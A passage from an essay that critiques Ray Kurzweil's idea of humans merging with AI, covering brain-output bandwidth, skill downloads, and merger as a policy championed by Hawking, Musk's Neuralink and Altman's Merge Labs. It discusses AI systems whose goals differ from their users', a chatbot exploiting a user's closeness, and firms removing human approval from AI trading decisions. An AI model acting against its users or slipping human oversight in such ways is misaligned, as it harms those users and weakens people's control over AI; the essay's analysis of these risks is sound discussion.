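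A more basic difficulty is that a signal in someone's brain may not be something she means to say. Suppose a woman in a meeting thinks of an insulting reply to her boss and decides against it. An implant that sent the insult anyway would be faster, but it would not be communicating what she meant. Jiang argues that a user has to select and confirm what the device decodes before it counts as her own communication, and that this step increasingly limits the speed as the hardware improves. So a merged machine would either wait for its user's approval, and run at her pace, or act on impulses she might have rejected.

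Kurzweil also expects people to download knowledge and skills, but the brain may be the bottleneck here too. Jiang points out that a pianist's skill depends on her own hands, hearing and years of correcting mistakes. A pattern of activity copied from her brain into a beginner's would have to fit the beginner's fingers too. Stimulating the right neurons might help him learn faster, but he would still have to practice. Jiang leaves aside purely factual knowledge, which might be easier to transfer.

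Kurzweil has a better answer than any of these. He has always expected the merger to provide more than a faster connection to computers, because his nanobots would add thinking capacity of their own. The extra thinking would happen in the added part and would not have to pass through the old brain, so the limit on human output would not limit what the combined mind could do.

But it would still limit how much of the combined mind's behavior came from the human part. At 10 bits per second, a person awake for sixteen hours makes choices amounting to 576,000 bits a day, or 72 kilobytes, which is less than a small photograph on a phone. That might be enough to steer a very powerful machine if the machine filled in everything else as the person would wish. Whether it did would depend on where its goals came from, as with the synthetic neocortex that looked for a job, no matter how good the connection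 was.

### Merger as a policy

Some people who share Kurzweil's hope for a merger treat it as something to work for before it is too late. In chapter 6, Kurzweil quotes one of them, Stephen Hawking, who told the German magazine *Focus* that computers would surpass human intelligence within decades, and that we "urgently need to develop direct connections to the brain" so that computers would add to human intelligence rather than oppose it. Kurzweil replies that Hawking can take comfort, because the work is already well under way. But Hawking was worried that computers would surpass us before those connections were ready, and the fact that work has started doesn't show that it will finish in time.

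Neuralink has a similar purpose, which Jiang describes as raising the bandwidth between humans and machines and achieving symbiosis with AI. It is starting with patients for medical and legal reasons, but Musk has long presented the larger goal as keeping people from being left behind. Because the company's case depends heavily on bandwidth, Zheng and Meister's findings are a more serious problem for it than for Kurzweil.

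Sam Altman, who now runs OpenAI, argued for merging with machines in a 2017 essay called "The Merge". He reasoned that two species that both want to be dominant will come into conflict, since only one can be. He concluded that merging was probably the best outcome because it would put everyone on one team. If people failed to work out how to merge, they might merely start up digital intelligence and then fade away. He thought the merger had already begun with phones and social media, and that it might eventually mean electrodes in the brain or just very close friendships with chatbots.

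Counting chatbot use as merging stretches the idea too far. A person can be very close to a friend who wants different things, and the closeness may only make it easier for the friend to take advantage of them. If talking to an AI all day counts as merging with it, then merging is easy, but it no longer gives a reason to expect that the AI shares the user's goals.

Altman has since helped to found Merge Labs, which announced itself in January 2026 with about $250 million from investors, including OpenAI. The company hopes to connect with neurons using molecules and ultrasound instead of electrodes implanted in brain tissue. This is still a research project, but if it worked, it would answer Bostrom's point about surgery and remove one of the main obstacles to reaching large numbers of people. OpenAI is also funding the development of AI that is separate from people, which is its main business.

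People who adopt merger as a policy have given up the strongest form of Kurzweil's claim, since no policy is needed if AI will be us anyway. When Hawking says "urgently" and Altman fears fading away, both assume that the machines could be separate from us when they arrive, which the merger argument was meant to rule out.

The policy would also have to produce a good implant early enough. For that, either implants would have to arrive sooner or separate AI would have to arrive later. Kurzweil opposes broad limits on a technology, so he would have to rely on implants arriving sooner. The figures from Neuralink and METR make that look unlikely. Someone who took the policy seriously would probably want to slow the development of separate AI until the interfaces were ready, but that would require the kind of international agreement that Kurzweil's open market was supposed to make unnecessary.

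Even an early merger would not stop people from building separate machines afterwards. Suppose two trading firms use equally good AI, but one has joined its system to an employee who must approve each decision. By the time she approves a trade, the other firm's system has already acted. Her firm would be under pressure to let its machine decide more on its own, and then to consider removing her. If a country required human approval, its firms would fall behind those of its rivals, as they would if it adopted Bostrom's taxes.

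A modest version of the policy might still help, since a few hundred merged researchers could perhaps understand advanced AI well enough to find its faults before it became dangerous. But they would need to be much better at this than unmerged researchers working with AI through a screen, and the evidence on bandwidth so far gives little reason to expect that.
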